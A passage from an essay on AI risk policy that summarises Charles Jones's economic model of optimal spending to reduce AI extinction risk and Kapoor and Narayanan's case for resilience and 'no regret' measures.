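Thierer's argument is strong against restricting useful technologies but weak against studying them. He also prefers to correct problems after they arise, which works only if they can still be corrected. A manufacturer can recall a car with faulty software, but nobody could recall mirror bacteria once they had spread. Thierer accepts that existential threats may require more serious consideration and perhaps controls.

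### How much to spend on AI's existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tries to work out how much a society should spend on a speculative risk, starting from the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its GDP, mostly because people limited their economic activity, to deal with a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 per cent of the population. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large.

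American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. But society should pay this much only if the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model in which spending is less effective. His baseline assumptions are:

- AI will be developed in any case, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it will kill everyone at the end of a ten-year period.
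- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.
- People care only about their own lives and consumption, with no value placed on future generations.

In symbols, the risk that remains after each person spends *x* is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the initial risk, φ is the share that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. The *e* in this equation is the mathematical constant, not the share of expected loss removed. People should keep spending until another dollar of protection is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption.

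With these assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
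| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values for the main assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. Most of the runs where it was zero combined a low risk with ineffective ways of reducing it.

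The result depends heavily on the initial risk. With Jones's other baseline values, optimal spending in his model is zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 per cent. Estimates from the 2022 forecasting tournament fall on both sides of this threshold. The AI experts' median of 3 per cent by 2100 would be about 0.4 per cent per decade if the risk were spread evenly, which would make optimal spending more than 5 per cent of GDP. The superforecasters' median would be about 0.05 per cent per decade, so optimal spending would be zero.

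That last result is probably too pessimistic about small sums. In the model, $100 million removes only about two millionths of the removable risk. The best early research could easily remove more, particularly if few people had worked on the problem before. At the other extreme, 15.8 per cent of American GDP is more than $4 trillion a year, and nobody knows whether researchers could use that much money productively. The right level of spending is therefore much less certain than the case for spending something. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't give the exact number.

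The model also leaves out other ways to save lives. Money for protection comes out of consumption, so Jones compares the benefits of AI safety with those of ordinary purchases. A government might find that vaccines or safer roads save more lives per dollar, and it would then have to compare AI safety with those programmes to rank the rival risks.

### Preparing without a probability

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan want governments to rely on a broad range of defences against AI risks. In their view, making AI systems behave as intended is only one of these, and resilience is the most neglected. Resilience means being able to absorb a shock and recover from it, whatever caused it. For example, a hospital with a backup can restore its records whether a criminal, a rogue AI or a burst pipe destroyed them.

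In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe how companies dealt with computer worms, which caused billions of dollars of damage, by improving their software, installing fixes faster and paying people to report faults. Nobody had to restrict access to the internet. For biological attacks, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

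The break-even formula shows why such measures need less agreement about speculative risks. If a measure also prevents *B* dollars' worth of familiar harm, the speculative risk has to justify only the rest of the cost:

*p*\* = (*c* − *B*) / (*e* × *L*)

In the first example, the research programme cost $100 million and broke even at a probability of 1 per cent. If it also prevented $70 million of familiar harm, the break-even probability, *p*\*, would fall to 0.3 per cent. If it prevented $100 million or more, it would be worthwhile even if the speculative risk were zero, so nobody would have to estimate the probability.

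*AI as Normal Technology* applies the term "no regret" to policies such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and more research on risks. People who disagree completely about extinction could support many of them. But these policies still cost money, and a government with a limited budget has to decide which to fund first. It may need to estimate the probability of a risk to decide how much to spend on a measure, even if it doesn't need that estimate to show that the measure is worthwhile.

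Some forms of resilience also conflict with protection against more speculative dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available, partly so that defenders can use it and no single company controls it, but they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend that policymakers proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. This advice makes sense if a superintelligent AI is unlikely or there will be plenty of warning, so it relies on the kind of probability judgement that resilience was supposed to make unnecessary.

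General preparation also helps less with harms from which nobody can recover. Stockpiles, backups and emergency plans could limit the damage from a pandemic or a cyberattack, but they would be useless after human extinction. They might still stop a smaller disaster from growing. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects, which would leave time to build such defences. If they are wrong about that pace, resilience will have less time to work and prevention will matter more.

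Governments have so far invested little in resilience, even though many people with opposing views on AI could support it. Kapoor and Narayanan blame weak government, because resilience requires legislators, agencies and local organisations to work together, while a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) gives an economic explanation for a similar neglect of plans for when prevention fails. Such plans benefit society broadly, but only a few organisations pay for them. A hospital or an AI company may therefore underinvest in preparation even when it agrees that the danger is real.
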